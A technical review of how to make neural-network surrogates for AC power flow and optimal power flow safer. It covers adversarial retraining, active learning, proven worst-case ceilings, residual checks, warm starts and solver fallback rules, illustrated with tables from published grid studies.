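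## Does training against the worst case make a surrogate safer?

Training against the worst case can reduce a surrogate's largest errors, but nobody has clearly measured by how much for AC models. The best evidence comes from small networks for DC optimal power flow, whose largest generator violations fell by about 60%. Proven upper bounds for AC dispatch networks have fallen much further, though part of that drop may come from tighter proofs rather than safer predictions.

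An engineer can add the bad inputs that a search finds to the training data, collect more training cases where errors are large, or penalise a proven upper bound on the violations during training.

### Adding the inputs that a search finds

Adversarial retraining is a loop:

1. Search the trained surrogate for allowed inputs with large errors.
2. Solve the power flow at each of these inputs and store the correct answer as a new training case.
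3. Retrain the surrogate on the old and new cases together.
4. Search again from new starting points, and repeat until the largest error found is small enough.

Outside power systems, alternately finding and removing violations in this way is a popular method for repairing neural networks, according to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023).

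The two-bus grid is a favourable case for the loop. Suppose a surrogate interpolates linearly between its training cases, which start at loads of 0 and 0.5 p.u. Above 0.5 p.u., it extends the line. Each round adds a training case at the load between 0 and 1.2 p.u. where the error is largest.

| Training loads (p.u.) | Largest error (p.u.) | Load where it occurs | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.5 | 0.130 | 1.20 | Too high |
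| 1.20 added | 0.042 | 0.95 | Too low |
| 0.95 added | 0.015 | 1.10 | Too low |
| 1.10 added | 0.008 | 0.75 | Too low |

Adding three new cases reduces the largest error by a factor of about 16. The first alone removes every false "safe", because the straight lines then run below the true voltage curve everywhere in the range.

A large network won't improve this neatly. It has many inputs, so correcting the error at one point may leave a similar error a short distance away, and retraining also changes the predictions everywhere else. Rivera and colleagues saw this on the 118-bus grid, where training only on hard cases made CANOS-PF much less accurate on ordinary ones. Adding a few cases may also have almost no effect. Parker's 87 adversarial inputs would make up less than 0.2% of a training set of 48,600 cases, so an engineer would probably have to give them extra weight or generate many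 cases near each one.

The correct answers used for retraining also need checking. If the search finds a low-voltage solution and the engineer stores it as the correct answer, the surrogate will learn to predict a false state of the grid.

Passing the old adversarial inputs is weak evidence of success, since the surrogate has now trained on them. A new search is a better test, but it can miss large errors if the solver doesn't converge. About a quarter of Parker's searches did not converge, and more might fail after retraining if the new surrogate is harder for the solver to handle, even if its errors are just as large. The engineer should therefore compare how many searches converge before and after retraining, and try a second search method.

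Parker suggests adding training cases with voltages near the 0.94 p.u. limit but does not test the idea. In related work, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019, *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*) trained a neural network to classify operating points of a 162-bus grid as safe or unsafe, allowing for the loss of any one component. It was right on 90.5% of test cases, but for 4.2% of them, changing the inputs by 0.1% was enough to create an adversarial example. They write that retraining with such examples could make the network more robust. Even if it did, that would be weak evidence that the method works for power flow surrogates, because a classifier only has to place a boundary correctly, while a surrogate has to predict dozens of continuous values.

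### Sampling more where errors are large

Active learning uses the surrogate's current errors to choose which new cases to solve. Solving cases is often the slowest part of building a dataset for AC optimal power flow, so it makes sense to spend that time where the surrogate is weakest.

Li, Klamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies*, tested this on grids of 89, 300 and 1,354 buses. They started with 2,000 solved cases and added 300 in each round:

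1. Sort the possible load patterns into 30 groups.
2. In each group, use solved validation cases to measure how sharply the surrogate's error changes with the loads. Groups with higher scores receive more of the 300 new cases.
3. Pick validation cases from the group, 40% of them the worst predicted and the rest at random.
4. For each one, find a similar unsolved load pattern that probably has the same active limits (the equipment limits that the best dispatch reaches), then solve it. A second network predicts which limits will be active.

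The active limits matter because the best dispatch changes abruptly when a generator or line reaches its limit. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a generator that costs 10 per unit of output and can supply 40 units, and another that costs 30. At a load of 40.51, the correct cost is 400 + 0.51 × 30, or about 415.3. A surrogate trained mostly on loads below 40 predicted 403.5, and one trained with more cases above 40 predicted 408.6, which is 43% less error. (The paper swaps the correct cost and the first prediction, but its percentages only work this way round.)

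On the three real test grids, the method needed fewer solved cases than its competitors to reach a given accuracy. It needed at least 1,200 fewer on the 89-bus grid and at least 600 fewer on the larger two.

The method's effect on the largest errors is unknown. Li and colleagues describe their evaluation as focused on worst-case errors, but the highest figure they report is the 90th percentile. In a test set of 1,000 cases, that figure doesn't measure how bad the 100 worst cases are. A surrogate's 90th-percentile error could fall while its largest error stayed the same or grew. The method also uses a random validation set to find weak spots, so if no validation case falls in a bad region, nothing directs new cases there. A search with an optimiser doesn't have this limitation.

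Li and colleagues also found that choosing more of the worst-predicted cases lowered the 90th-percentile error, while a more even mixture gave the lowest average error. The best mixture therefore depends on whether rare failures or average error matters more to the user.

The power flow equations contain no equipment limits, so a power flow surrogate would need another way to recognise similar cases. It might use the lowest voltage on the grid or the remaining distance to the nose of the power-voltage curve.

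A simpler option is to train on a wider range of loads than the surrogate will meet in use. Venzke and colleagues found that the worst violations of their DC networks lay at the edges of the training range, and that widening the range lowered the guaranteed worst case. In 24 of 35 evaluations, the worst line violation was on a line connected to the reference bus, which has to absorb any mismatch between predicted generation and load.

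### Penalising violations at random points

Training can also penalise broken limits at inputs for which no solution has been computed. In their 2021 study of DC optimal power flow, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis drew 100,000 random load patterns and left half of them unsolved. For that half, training penalised any discrepancy between the predicted dispatch and the conditions that an optimal dispatch must meet.

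The simplest of the penalties tested added up the amounts by which generators exceeded their limits. Others squared those amounts or applied an exponential to them, which puts more weight on large violations. The last penalty included all the conditions for an optimal dispatch. The table gives the largest generator violation, in megawatts, anywhere in the load range.

| Grid | No penalty | Simple sum | Squared | Exponential | All conditions |
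|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | 365 | 265 | 195 | 144 | 133 |
| 118-bus | 572 | 246 | 209 | 177 | 209 |
| 162-bus | 1,725 | 861 | 792 | 672 | 696 |

This is the most convincing evidence that training can reduce a worst case. The networks that predict the dispatch have only 60 ReLUs, so a mixed-integer solver can find the exact worst case instead of an upper bound on it. The decreases in the table therefore can't come from a tighter bound.

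The training also made some results worse. On the 118-bus grid, the network trained on all the conditions had a higher average generator violation, which rose from 0.66 to 3.01 megawatts, even though its largest violation fell from 572 to 209 megawatts. On the 162-bus grid, the largest excess cost rose from 58% to 69%, although Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis report that this measure improved on all three grids. Training took almost three times as long. They also tried several weights for the penalties and kept those with the smallest worst case, so some of the improvement comes from that selection.

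### Putting the ceiling into the training objective

Random points can still miss the worst input, so in *Minimizing Worst-Case Violations of Neural Networks*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2022) moved the worst-case calculation into training. According to Giraud and colleagues, this required several networks and a computationally demanding optimisation at every step, so it scaled poorly to large networks.

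Giraud and colleagues replace the exact optimisation with CROWN, which computes a ceiling quickly by tracing straight-line bounds through the network. They train AC optimal power flow surrogates on grids of 57, 118, 300 and 793 buses. Their objective has the form

loss = error on solved cases + violations in those cases + Λ × (proven ceilings on violations over the whole load range).

The weight Λ sets how much the ceilings count in the training objective. Because each ceiling is a formula in the network's parameters, the training program can calculate how to change the parameters to lower it. The ceilings cover every load pattern in the range, so this part of the objective doesn't depend on which cases are in the training set.

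A "power network" predicts only generator settings, so the training objective can include ceilings only on those settings. A "voltage network" predicts every bus voltage, and fixed formulas give the other quantities, so its objective can also include ceilings on line currents and generator outputs.

Those formulas contain curves and products, which the fast version of CROWN can't handle directly. The first version of the paper, from 2025, describes two substitutes. One estimates a voltage's magnitude from the absolute values of its two parts. It uses the larger value or the sum of both divided by √2, whichever is greater. The estimate is never too high but can be about 8% too low. For parts of 0.924 and 0.383, the true magnitude is 1.0 and the estimate is 0.924.

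The other substitute bounds the product of a voltage part and a current part with straight lines set by the range of each part. If the voltage part lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the current part between 0 and 2, the lines allow a product between 0.9 and 1.1 at the point where both parts equal 1. If the current range narrows to 0.5 to 1.5, they allow only 0.95 to 1.05. Training that narrows the ranges therefore tightens the bounds, even at points where the prediction hasn't changed.

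### What the training changed

Giraud and colleagues later revised the paper with new results. The table shows the revised results for the voltage networks. Each cell lists violations of equipment limits in per unit, first for ordinary training and then for training with the ceilings.

| Grid | Active power: largest in test cases | Active power: proven ceiling | Voltage: largest in test cases | Voltage: proven ceiling |
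|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57-bus | 0.10 → 0.30 | 69 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 3.44 → 0.13 |
| 118-bus | 1.21 → 1.48 | 71 → 2.32 | 0.03 → 0.02 | 1.32 → 0.38 |
| 300-bus | 3.80 → 3.70 | 172 → 17.2 | 0.13 → 0.08 | 2.73 → 0.37 |
| 793-bus | 0.75 → 0.76 | 3,820 → 4.66 | 0.01 → 0.05 | 53.0 → 0.35 |

On the 793-bus grid, the ceiling on active power violations fell by a factor of about 820 and the ceiling on voltage violations by a factor of about 150. The largest violations in the test cases barely changed for active power and rose slightly for voltage. On the 57-bus grid, the ceiling on active power violations fell by a factor of about 100, but the largest active power violation in the test cases tripled.

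Training against the worst case increased the training time for the 793-bus voltage network from 19.9 to 28.3 hours, a factor of 1.42. On the 57-bus grid, the factor was only 1.12. The extra time seems worthwhile if the network is safer.

The loss of accuracy on the largest grid is more worrying. The predicted voltages imply a certain demand at each load bus, and Giraud and colleagues score how well this matches the demand the network was given. The average score per load fell from 89.5% to 84.9% for active power and from 81.7% to 72.0% for reactive power. On the 300-bus grid, both scores improved slightly, so the loss isn't inevitable.

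Giraud and colleagues conclude that the neural network learns the set of workable states more precisely, rather than merely keeping its predictions away from the limits. The 300-bus scores fit that explanation, but the 793-bus scores do not.

The penalty also averages the ceilings over the whole grid, so it does less for the single worst case than its name suggests. In the 118-bus voltage network, more than 70% of the generator constraints ended up with ceilings below 0.5% of the generator's capacity, but one generator's ceiling was still 10.8%. Penalising the largest ceiling, or squaring each one, would give such outliers more weight.

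### A safer network or a tighter proof?

The true worst violation lies between the largest one found in the test cases and the proven ceiling. For active power on the 793-bus grid, this range is 0.75 to 3,820 p.u. with ordinary training and 0.76 to 4.66 p.u. with training that uses the ceilings. Because the ranges overlap, the true worst violation could have fallen, for example from 1,000 to 2 p.u., or risen, for example from 1 to 4 p.u.

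Adding a weight w to the tiny network used earlier to explain relaxations shows how a ceiling can fall while every prediction stays the same:

y = w·ReLU(x) − w·ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1.

The output is still always zero, but a linear relaxation now gives an upper bound of 0.5w. If training reduces w from 10 to 0.1, the bound falls from 5 to 0.05 without changing how safe the network is.

Several results suggest that something similar happened here. Giraud and colleagues attribute the largest ceilings on generator power to loose, time-limited proofs. They explain that power is so sensitive because, on a line with a reactance of 0.0002 p.u., a voltage error of 0.01 p.u. becomes a current error of about 50 p.u. Slack of the same size in the proof has the same effect, so a slightly loose range for two neighbouring voltages can produce an absurdly high ceiling on the power between them.

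The first version of the paper also proved a ceiling on the mismatch between the current injected at each bus and the currents leaving through its lines. The voltage network's formulas calculate both from the same predicted voltages, so they should nearly cancel whatever the network predicts. The largest mismatch in the test cases on any of the four grids was 0.0014 p.u., but the proven ceiling on the 793-bus grid was 12.8 p.u. with ordinary training and 9.17 p.u. when the training objective included the ceilings. Almost all of both ceilings must therefore come from slack in the proof.

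The two versions of the paper also give good reason not to read the ceiling for an ordinary network as a measure of how badly it behaves. For the ordinary 793-bus voltage network, the ceiling on active power rose from 86 p.u. in the first version to 3,820 in the revised one, while the largest violation in the test cases fell from 3.44 to 0.75. The networks and test sets differ between the versions, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

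Still, some of the improvement is probably real. The DC results show that penalties can lower a true maximum, and the test cases might never come close to the worst input. In the first version, Giraud and colleagues generated loads that tend to rise and fall together, but the ceilings also cover patterns in which one load is at its highest and its neighbour at its lowest. An ordinary network could perform much worse on those patterns than on any test case.

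A tighter proven bound is useful even if the predictions are no safer, because an operator can rely only on what someone has proved, and a ceiling of 4.66 p.u. rules out far more than one of 3,820 p.u. But the published results give much stronger evidence that training against the worst case makes a surrogate easier to verify than that it makes the surrogate safer.

A network that is easier to verify doesn't necessarily have smaller limit violations. Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies*, argue that narrow networks should be easier to verify, though they don't run a verifier. On a 118-bus grid, the largest limit violation in the test cases was 0.18 p.u. for their network with two layers of 50 units, and 0.006 p.u. for a network with two layers of 472 units trained on absolute errors. The wider network had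 a larger mean power-balance error, however.

### How to tell them apart

The most useful experiment would search both 793-bus networks for the largest violation each can actually produce. This is simpler than Parker's search because a voltage network's violation depends only on the loads and fixed formulas. A program can therefore run gradient ascent on the violation from thousands of starting load patterns without solving a power flow. Every violation it finds is real.

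If the search found violations of, say, 50 p.u. in the ordinary network, training with the ceilings would have made the network safer, because the proof rules out anything above 4.66 p.u. in the network trained that way. If it found about 1 p.u. in both, most of the fall in the ceiling would probably be due to a tighter proof. If it found 1 p.u. in the ordinary network and 4 p.u. in the other, that would suggest the training had made the network less safe.

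A search can miss the worst input, so the ordinary network also needs a tighter upper bound on its worst case. On the larger grids, running the verifier for days instead of minutes might provide one. On the 57-bus grid, the exact worst case for high voltages should be computable, because the network in the first version had 75 ReLUs and Venzke and colleagues found exact maxima for networks with 150 in a few minutes.

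The squared voltage magnitude is quadratic, but a mixed-integer program can avoid it by maximising the linear expression v_r cos φ + v_i sin φ, where v_r and v_i are the real and imaginary parts of the voltage and φ is a fixed direction. Repeating the calculation for 36 directions, 10 degrees apart, gives the largest magnitude to within 0.4%, because the direction of the largest voltage is never more than 5 degrees from one of them.

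Each network should also be trained several times. Rivera and colleagues found that CANOS-PF's largest errors varied a lot between training runs, so a difference between two single networks could easily be due to chance.

### Is 0.35 p.u. low enough to use?

A ceiling of 0.35 p.u. on voltage violations is too high for running a grid. With limits of 0.94 and 1.06 p.u., it only keeps the predicted voltage between 0.59 and 1.41 p.u. The permitted range is 0.12 p.u. wide, so a violation could be almost three times that width. Giraud and colleagues accept that the ceiling might need to fall further before utilities could use such networks widely.

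An operator might compensate by training the network with stricter limits. If the violation can't exceed 0.02 p.u., aiming for voltages between 0.96 and 1.04 keeps the predictions inside the real limits. With a ceiling of 0.06, only 1.00 would remain. The actual ceiling would have to fall by a factor of about six for this approach to work at all, and by roughly 20 to leave a reasonable choice of voltages. Even the 57-bus ceiling of 0.13 is too high. The operator would also have to verify the retrained network again, because its ceiling could be different.

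Some of the other guarantees are already usable. Training with the ceilings eliminated line overloads in the 57-bus voltage network, and the proof covers every load pattern in the range. On the 793-bus grid, however, the line ceiling was still 2.12, which would allow a current of about three times a line's rating.

Giraud and colleagues consider the remaining violations in generator power less serious, because an operator can cut each setting back to its limit. In Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, this kind of clipping removed every limit violation in the predictions and raised the average excess cost only from 0.05% to 0.07%. But if an operator cuts one generator's output by as much as 466 megawatts, the ceiling for the 793-bus system, other generators have to make up the difference, which could overload a line.

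### Would the same training help a power flow surrogate?

Applying Giraud and colleagues' penalty unchanged to a power flow surrogate could make it more dangerous. Penalising violations pushes a dispatch surrogate towards a correct answer, but the correct answer for a power flow surrogate may violate a limit. If training penalised every predicted voltage below 0.94 p.u., the surrogate would learn to predict 0.94 where the true voltage is 0.90, which is the false "safe" result that Parker's search looks for. Clipping predicted voltages to their limits would cause the same error.

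The penalty would instead have to use an upper bound on the error. Computing that bound requires bounds on the true power flow solution, which Giraud and colleagues leave to future work.

Until then, an engineer could penalise a ceiling on the power-balance residual, which depends only on the predicted voltages and the known inputs. But the residual is also zero at a low-voltage solution, and it is not very informative near the nose. Its ceiling would also contain the same products of voltages and currents that loosened the other ceilings. For a surrogate like CANOS-PF, with 15 rounds of message passing, the bounds might be too loose to guide the training.

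Adversarial retraining avoids these difficulties because it needs only a search program and a conventional solver. It gives no guarantee, but repeating Parker's full set of searches after each retraining would take only about three hours on the 14-bus grid.

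## Can a wrong prediction be caught before it is used?

An operator can catch many wrong predictions by substituting them into the power flow equations and measuring the residual. This check takes almost no computing time, but it is weakest near voltage collapse, where a large voltage error may leave only a small residual. Starting a conventional solver from the prediction removes the error, but loses most of the surrogate's speed advantage.

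### Would a residual check have caught Parker's inputs?

Checking the power-balance residual would probably have caught most of the wrong predictions. On the 87 adversarial inputs, the residual averaged 0.3 p.u. with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the largest training value was 0.017. This is an inference from the published averages, because Parker did not test a detector.

Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, limits how many values can lie far below an average. With these figures, if an operator rejected every prediction with a residual above 0.017, at most 11% of the adversarial inputs could pass. Parker rounds both figures to one digit, so the limit could be as high as 29%. The check would therefore flag at least 62 of the 87 inputs. Only 23 of the 87 came from the maximum-error search, so at least 39 of the flagged inputs would be false "safe" results.

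A threshold of 0.017 might raise too many false alarms, because Parker's training figures are probably averages over batches of 64 cases, and single cases vary about eight times as much as such averages. If the figures are batch averages, then by the same inequality a threshold of 0.05 would reject fewer than 1 in 200 training cases and still flag at least 56 of the adversarial inputs.

Those training cases all describe an intact grid. On the 118-bus grid, CANOS-PF's average residual was 18 times higher for cases close to infeasibility than for ordinary intact ones, so a fixed threshold would flag far more predictions when the grid is close to infeasibility.

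The surrogate's design can also hide errors from the check, as at CANOS-PF's reference bus. *Residual Power Flow for Neural Solvers* (Stiasny and Cremer, 2026) describes the same effect at PV buses when a surrogate predicts only voltages and uses them to calculate the reactive power at those buses. In the paper's 9-bus test, a third of the reactive residuals were zero for this reason, although the calculated reactive powers were wrong.

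### Large errors with small residuals

On the two-bus grid, a prediction that is too high by e leaves a residual of

(10V − 5)e + 5e²,

where V is the true voltage. The factor 10V − 5 is the slope of the balance equation, which falls to zero at the nose. The table shows the residual from an over-prediction of 0.13 p.u., which is the straight-line surrogate's largest error for loads up to 1.2. The last column shows how large an over-prediction could pass a threshold of 0.2.

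| Load Q (p.u.) | True voltage | Residual from an over-prediction of 0.13 | Largest over-prediction that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.887 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| 1.0 | 0.724 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 1.2 | 0.600 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1.25 | 0.500 | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The same voltage error leaves about seven times less residual at the nose than at a load of 0.5.

In a larger grid, the Jacobian J takes the place of the slope. For a small error vector e, the residual vector r is approximately Je. If σ is the smallest singular value of J, meaning the least amount by which J can stretch a vector of length one, then

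size of e ≤ (size of r) / σ, approximately.

*Newton's Lantern* (Bose, Hilmarsson and Suri, 2026) plots σ for the 14-bus grid as the load grows, and σ falls towards zero at the collapse point. At one moderately loaded state, σ was about 0.027. By the formula, a prediction with a total mismatch of only 0.001 p.u. could then be wrong by almost 0.04, measured in a mixture of per-unit voltages and angles in radians. This is the worst case, and an error of the same size in most other directions would leave a larger mismatch.

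An engineer can partly correct for the weakness near the nose by dividing the residual by the slope at the prediction, which is one step of Newton's method. For the over-prediction of 0.13, this gives an estimated error of 0.11 at a load of 0.5 and 0.09 at a load of 1.2. These are much closer together than the raw residuals of 0.59 and 0.21, although both are too low. On a large grid, the calculation takes about as long as one solver iteration, which is only part of a full solution.

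An adversarial search could also look for errors that escape the check, by maximising the error as before while keeping the residual below the operator's threshold. This condition should be easy to add, because the residual is a short formula in quantities the search already contains. There appears to be no published search of this kind.

On the two-bus grid, the condition helps very little. With loads up to 1.2 and a threshold of 0.2, it lowers the straight-line surrogate's largest over-prediction from 0.13, at a load of 1.2, to 0.11, at a load of 1.17. Large grids probably also have inputs that meet the condition despite large errors, since errors along the usual voltage patterns left little residual in Kim and colleagues' tests on the British grid.

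### Starting the solver from the prediction

A warm start uses the surrogate's prediction as the first guess for Newton's method instead of a flat start. If the solver converges, its answer satisfies the power flow equations to within the tolerance, even if the prediction was inaccurate.

Newton's method can still converge to the wrong solution when it starts from a surrogate's prediction. On the two-bus grid, it reaches the normal solution from any voltage above 0.5 p.u. and the low-voltage solution from any voltage below that. At a load of 0.5, the prediction would have to be 0.39 p.u. too low to cause this error, but at a load of 1.2, slightly more than 0.10 p.u. too low is enough, and the solver returns 0.4 p.u. instead of 0.6. A flat start avoids this problem here because it always begins at 1 p.u.

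Bose and colleagues tested warm starts on PFΔ cases close to voltage collapse. They first trained networks on stable cases, then continued training on difficult ones. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the power-balance residual, while Newton's Lantern used reinforcement learning to reduce the number of solver iterations. Each table cell gives the number of cases solved out of 30 and the average number of iterations for the solved cases. The last column gives the approximate number of iterations needed on similar cases when the solver starts from the exact answer.

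| Grid | Flat start | Ordinary fine-tuning | Newton's Lantern | Exact answer as start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 118-bus | 30 / 18.5 | 30 / 17.4 | 30 / 17.4 | 11 |
| 500-bus | 30 / 15.2 | 27 / 15.0 | 30 / 15.0 | 5 |
| 2,000-bus | 0 / – | 30 / 14.9 | 30 / 14.0 | 12 |

On the two smaller grids, the warm starts saved about one iteration at most. On the 500-bus grid, ordinary fine-tuning made the solver fail on three cases it could solve from a flat start. The benefit is much clearer on the 2,000-bus grid, where the flat start solved no cases, although a different Newton program might have done better.

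The success of Newton's Lantern on the largest grid may also depend on the training run. Over five runs, the average rose to 26 iterations with a standard deviation of 14, which Bose and colleagues attribute to a few hard cases in each run. They count an unsolved case as 1,000 iterations, so one or two failures could explain the increase.

Neither the residual nor the distance from the true solution predicted which starting points would let the solver converge. On the 2,000-bus grid, a starting point based on DC power flow was closer to the solution than any of the networks' predictions, but the solver failed from it in all 30 cases. Predictions from Newton's Lantern had a larger residual than those from ordinary fine-tuning (1.36 against 0.99 p.u.), yet the solver needed fewer iterations. Bose and colleagues explain this by the direction of the error. Near collapse, Newton's method tolerates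 errors in some directions much better than in others, and the region from which it converges shrinks roughly in proportion to σ.

Warm starts lose nearly all of the surrogate's speed advantage. In *Scale-Adaptive Power Flow Analysis with Local Topology Slicing and Multi-Task Graph Learning* (2026), the surrogate alone was 535 and 233 times faster than Newton's method on two systems. Using its predictions as warm starts for 20,000 heavily loaded cases per system shortened the solver's runtime by only 16% and 20%, but the convergence rate rose by 40% on one system.

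Some reported gains depend on a weak baseline. *Data driven approach towards more efficient Newton-Raphson power flow calculation* (2025) found that Newton's method failed on all 100 test cases when every voltage magnitude and angle started at zero. Starting the magnitudes at 1 p.u. would have been a fairer comparison for the study's learned starting points.

The reduction in iterations can be larger for AC optimal power flow, which takes a solver many more iterations to solve. Bhan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *GridSFM*, trained one graph network on 54 grids and fine-tuned it for each test grid with 100 solved cases. Starting the solver from the network's predictions cut the median number of iterations from 232.5 to 69. Starting from the optimal solution itself still took 26, because the solver needs some iterations to confirm that it is optimal.

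Bhan and colleagues also found that a bad warm start can be much worse than none. On a 10,000-bus grid, the solver converged in none of 100 cases when it started from GridSFM's predictions without fine-tuning, but in all 100 from a flat start. After fine-tuning, it converged in all 100 cases from the predictions, and the flat start took about 3.3 times as many iterations. On a 6,470-bus grid, even the fine-tuned predictions saved almost nothing.

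### Repairing a dispatch

Feasibility repair changes a predicted dispatch until it satisfies the grid's equations and limits. For a linear dispatch problem, a formula can do part of this. *End-to-End Feasible Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Economic Dispatch* (Chen, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck, 2023) adds such a formula as the last stage of the neural network. Suppose demand is 100 megawatts and the network predicts 50 from a generator that can produce up to 80, and 30 from one that can produce up to 40. The dispatch is 20 megawatts short and the generators have 40 to spare, so the formula raises each one halfway to its maximum, to 65 and 35.

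This stage guarantees that generation matches demand within the generators' limits, and a similar one guarantees the required reserves. The formulas take almost no time to compute, so the method stays nearly as fast, even on grids with up to 30,000 buses. But the dispatch can still overload a line, since overloads are only penalized, and the linear model leaves out voltages and losses. In an AC grid, losses depend on the voltages, so a simple rescaling can't balance the power exactly.

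Bhan and colleagues repair AC dispatches by solving for the nearest point that satisfies every equation and limit. They prove that this point is unique if the prediction lies within σ/(2M) of a locally optimal solution, where σ is a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of the equations and active limits, and M measures how sharply the equations can curve.

The guarantee may cover only tiny errors. M is 10(1 + highest voltage limit) times the largest total line admittance at any bus. With a voltage limit of 1.06 p.u. and an admittance of 50 p.u., M is 1,030. If σ were 0.1, the allowed distance would be about 0.00005. An operator also can't check this condition beforehand without knowing the optimal solution. The repair worked for every fine-tuned prediction in the experiments, which is much better than the theorem guarantees.

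The repaired dispatch can still be expensive. On the 6,470-bus grid, repairing the predictions of a plain layered network took about 3.6 times fewer iterations than solving the full problem, but the resulting cost was 33% away from the optimum. Repairing GridSFM's predictions took 3.2 times fewer iterations and left a gap of 2%. On the 10,000-bus grid, the reduction was 6.4 times and the gap was 0.57%.

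This kind of repair is less useful for a power flow surrogate. A dispatch problem usually has many workable answers, but a power flow with given inputs usually has only one normal solution, and finding it means solving the power flow.

### Adjusting the surrogate for each case

Test-time training changes a surrogate's parameters separately for each new input. Dogoulis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Test Time Training for AC Power Flow Surrogates*, use the power flow equations as the guide, so they need no solved answer for the new case:

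1. Make an ordinary prediction.
2. Calculate its squared residuals and add penalties for voltages and line flows outside their limits.
3. Adjust a small part of the network, such as its last layer, to reduce the total.
4. Predict again, and repeat a few times.

Dogoulis and colleagues tested PowerFlowNet and another graph network, MF-GNN, on four grids. The table gives the root-mean-square mismatch in active power, apparently in per unit, before and after the adjustment. The times are from the conference version of their paper, where they also suggest using the results as warm starts.

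| Grid | PowerFlowNet mismatch | MF-GNN mismatch | PowerFlowNet time | Newton's method time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 0.92 → 0.047 | 0.19 → 0.005 | 3 → 17 ms | 19 ms |
| 118-bus | 1.67 → 0.053 | 1.80 → 0.035 | 3 → 18 ms | 23 ms |
| 300-bus | 9.39 → 1.08 | 5.63 → 0.79 | 3 → 18 ms | 30 ms |
| 1,354-bus | 9.12 → 0.72 | 56.0 → 1.35 | 3 → 33 ms | 69 ms |

The method reduces the mismatches by a factor of about 7 to 50 but doesn't guarantee that they become small. On the 300-bus grid, PowerFlowNet's remaining mismatch is more than 100 megawatts on the usual base. The smallest mismatch on the two smaller grids, 0.005, is thousands of times larger than the 10⁻⁶ that conventional solvers typically reach, although Dogoulis and colleagues describe the results on those grids as approaching such a solver's tolerance.

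PowerFlowNet loses most of its speed advantage over Newton's method. It goes from about six times faster to 1.1 times faster on the 14-bus grid, and from 23 times faster to about twice as fast on the 1,354-bus grid. The Newton solver in this comparison also seems slow. Donnot and colleagues estimate 8.9 million 14-bus solutions a minute, or about 0.007 milliseconds each, although they used different hardware and solved the cases in bulk.

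As in ordinary training, the limit penalties could make the surrogate less accurate. Suppose the surrogate already predicts the correct voltage of 0.60 on the two-bus grid at a load of 1.2. With a lower limit of 0.94 and equal weight on the squared residual and the squared violation, their sum is lowest at a voltage of about 0.69. The adjustment would therefore make the prediction about 0.09 too high, bringing it closer to being wrongly classed as safe.

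Dogoulis and colleagues report that predicted limit violations fell sharply. For power flow, that is an improvement only where the original prediction of a violation was wrong, because a correct solution can violate limits. An engineer could avoid the bias toward predictions within limits by removing the limit penalties.

### A surrogate designed around the residual

Stiasny and Cremer's Residual Power Flow avoids the fixed bus types that can hide errors. It treats each generator, load and line as a source of current that depends on its settings and the voltages. The residual measures how far the currents at each bus and the voltage angles around each loop are from adding up to zero.

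A neural network learns the voltages that minimise this residual, including for settings with no exact solution. A separate optimiser then adjusts a generator's output until the residual reaches its minimum. This adjustment takes over the role of the reference bus.

Stiasny and Cremer trained the network on 2,000 cases of a 9-bus grid and tested it on 1,000. The error in the adjusted generator output was mostly below 0.001 p.u., and the cases with larger errors also had visibly larger residuals. This is direct evidence that a residual can identify poor predictions, but only on a small grid in fairly ordinary conditions. Training on settings without an exact solution reduced the residual error on such settings more than tenfold. But those settings mostly had the wrong total generation, so the test doesn't show whether the method recognises voltage collapse.

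The method doesn't guarantee an exact answer, because the final voltages still come from the neural network. One evaluation takes about 30 microseconds on a laptop, and the optimiser needs several. Donnot and colleagues estimate that a fast conventional solver can solve a 14-bus grid in less time, so the method could only be faster on larger grids or more complicated tasks.

### When should the full solver take over?

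A fallback rule keeps the surrogate's answer if it passes a check and otherwise sends the case to the solver. The speed then depends mainly on how many cases fail the check. The next table assumes 5,000 possible outages and a check that takes no time. It uses Dogoulis and colleagues' times for the 300-bus grid, which are 0.2 milliseconds for MF-GNN and 29.9 milliseconds for Newton's method.

| Share sent to the solver | Total time | Speed-up over solving every case |
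|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 s | 60 times |
| 10% | 16 s | 9 times |
| 50% | 76 s | 2 times |

MF-GNN would gain very little from such a rule, because its typical mismatch on this grid was 5.6 p.u. and nearly every prediction would fail a sensible residual check. The share that passes is easier to study for GENCO, because Puech and colleagues report how many of its predictions stay below various residual thresholds with up to 20 components out of service. With ten out, at the buses where no power enters or leaves the grid, GENCO had more low-residual predictions than DC power flow at every threshold.

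The operator could also send a case to the solver whenever a predicted voltage is close to its limit. Parker's 64 false "safe" results had true voltages of at most 0.90 p.u. and errors of 0.04 to 0.06, so the surrogate predicted about 0.96 at most. Solving every case with a predicted voltage below 0.97 would have caught all of them. But Parker's search wasn't designed to defeat this rule. The largest voltage error in the other search was 0.08, which could make a true voltage of 0.93 look like 1.01.

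Calibrated uncertainty is a systematic way to choose the margin. For example, an engineer could measure the surrogate's largest voltage error in each of 1,999 solved cases held out of training, and use the 1,980th smallest of these errors as the margin. If a new case comes from the same distribution, its largest error will be within that margin with at least 99% probability. The guarantee doesn't cover an input that a search or a dispatch program selected, or a storm unlike anything in the 1,999 cases. A single margin also tends to be too wide on easy cases and too narrow near the nose of the power-voltage curve.

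The solver may fail on some cases, as it did from a flat start on all 30 of the 2,000-bus cases. An operator can then try a different starting point or approach the failed case in small steps from a solved one. If that fails too, the safest choice is to treat the outage as dangerous until an engineer has examined it, because a failed solve can mean that no steady state exists.
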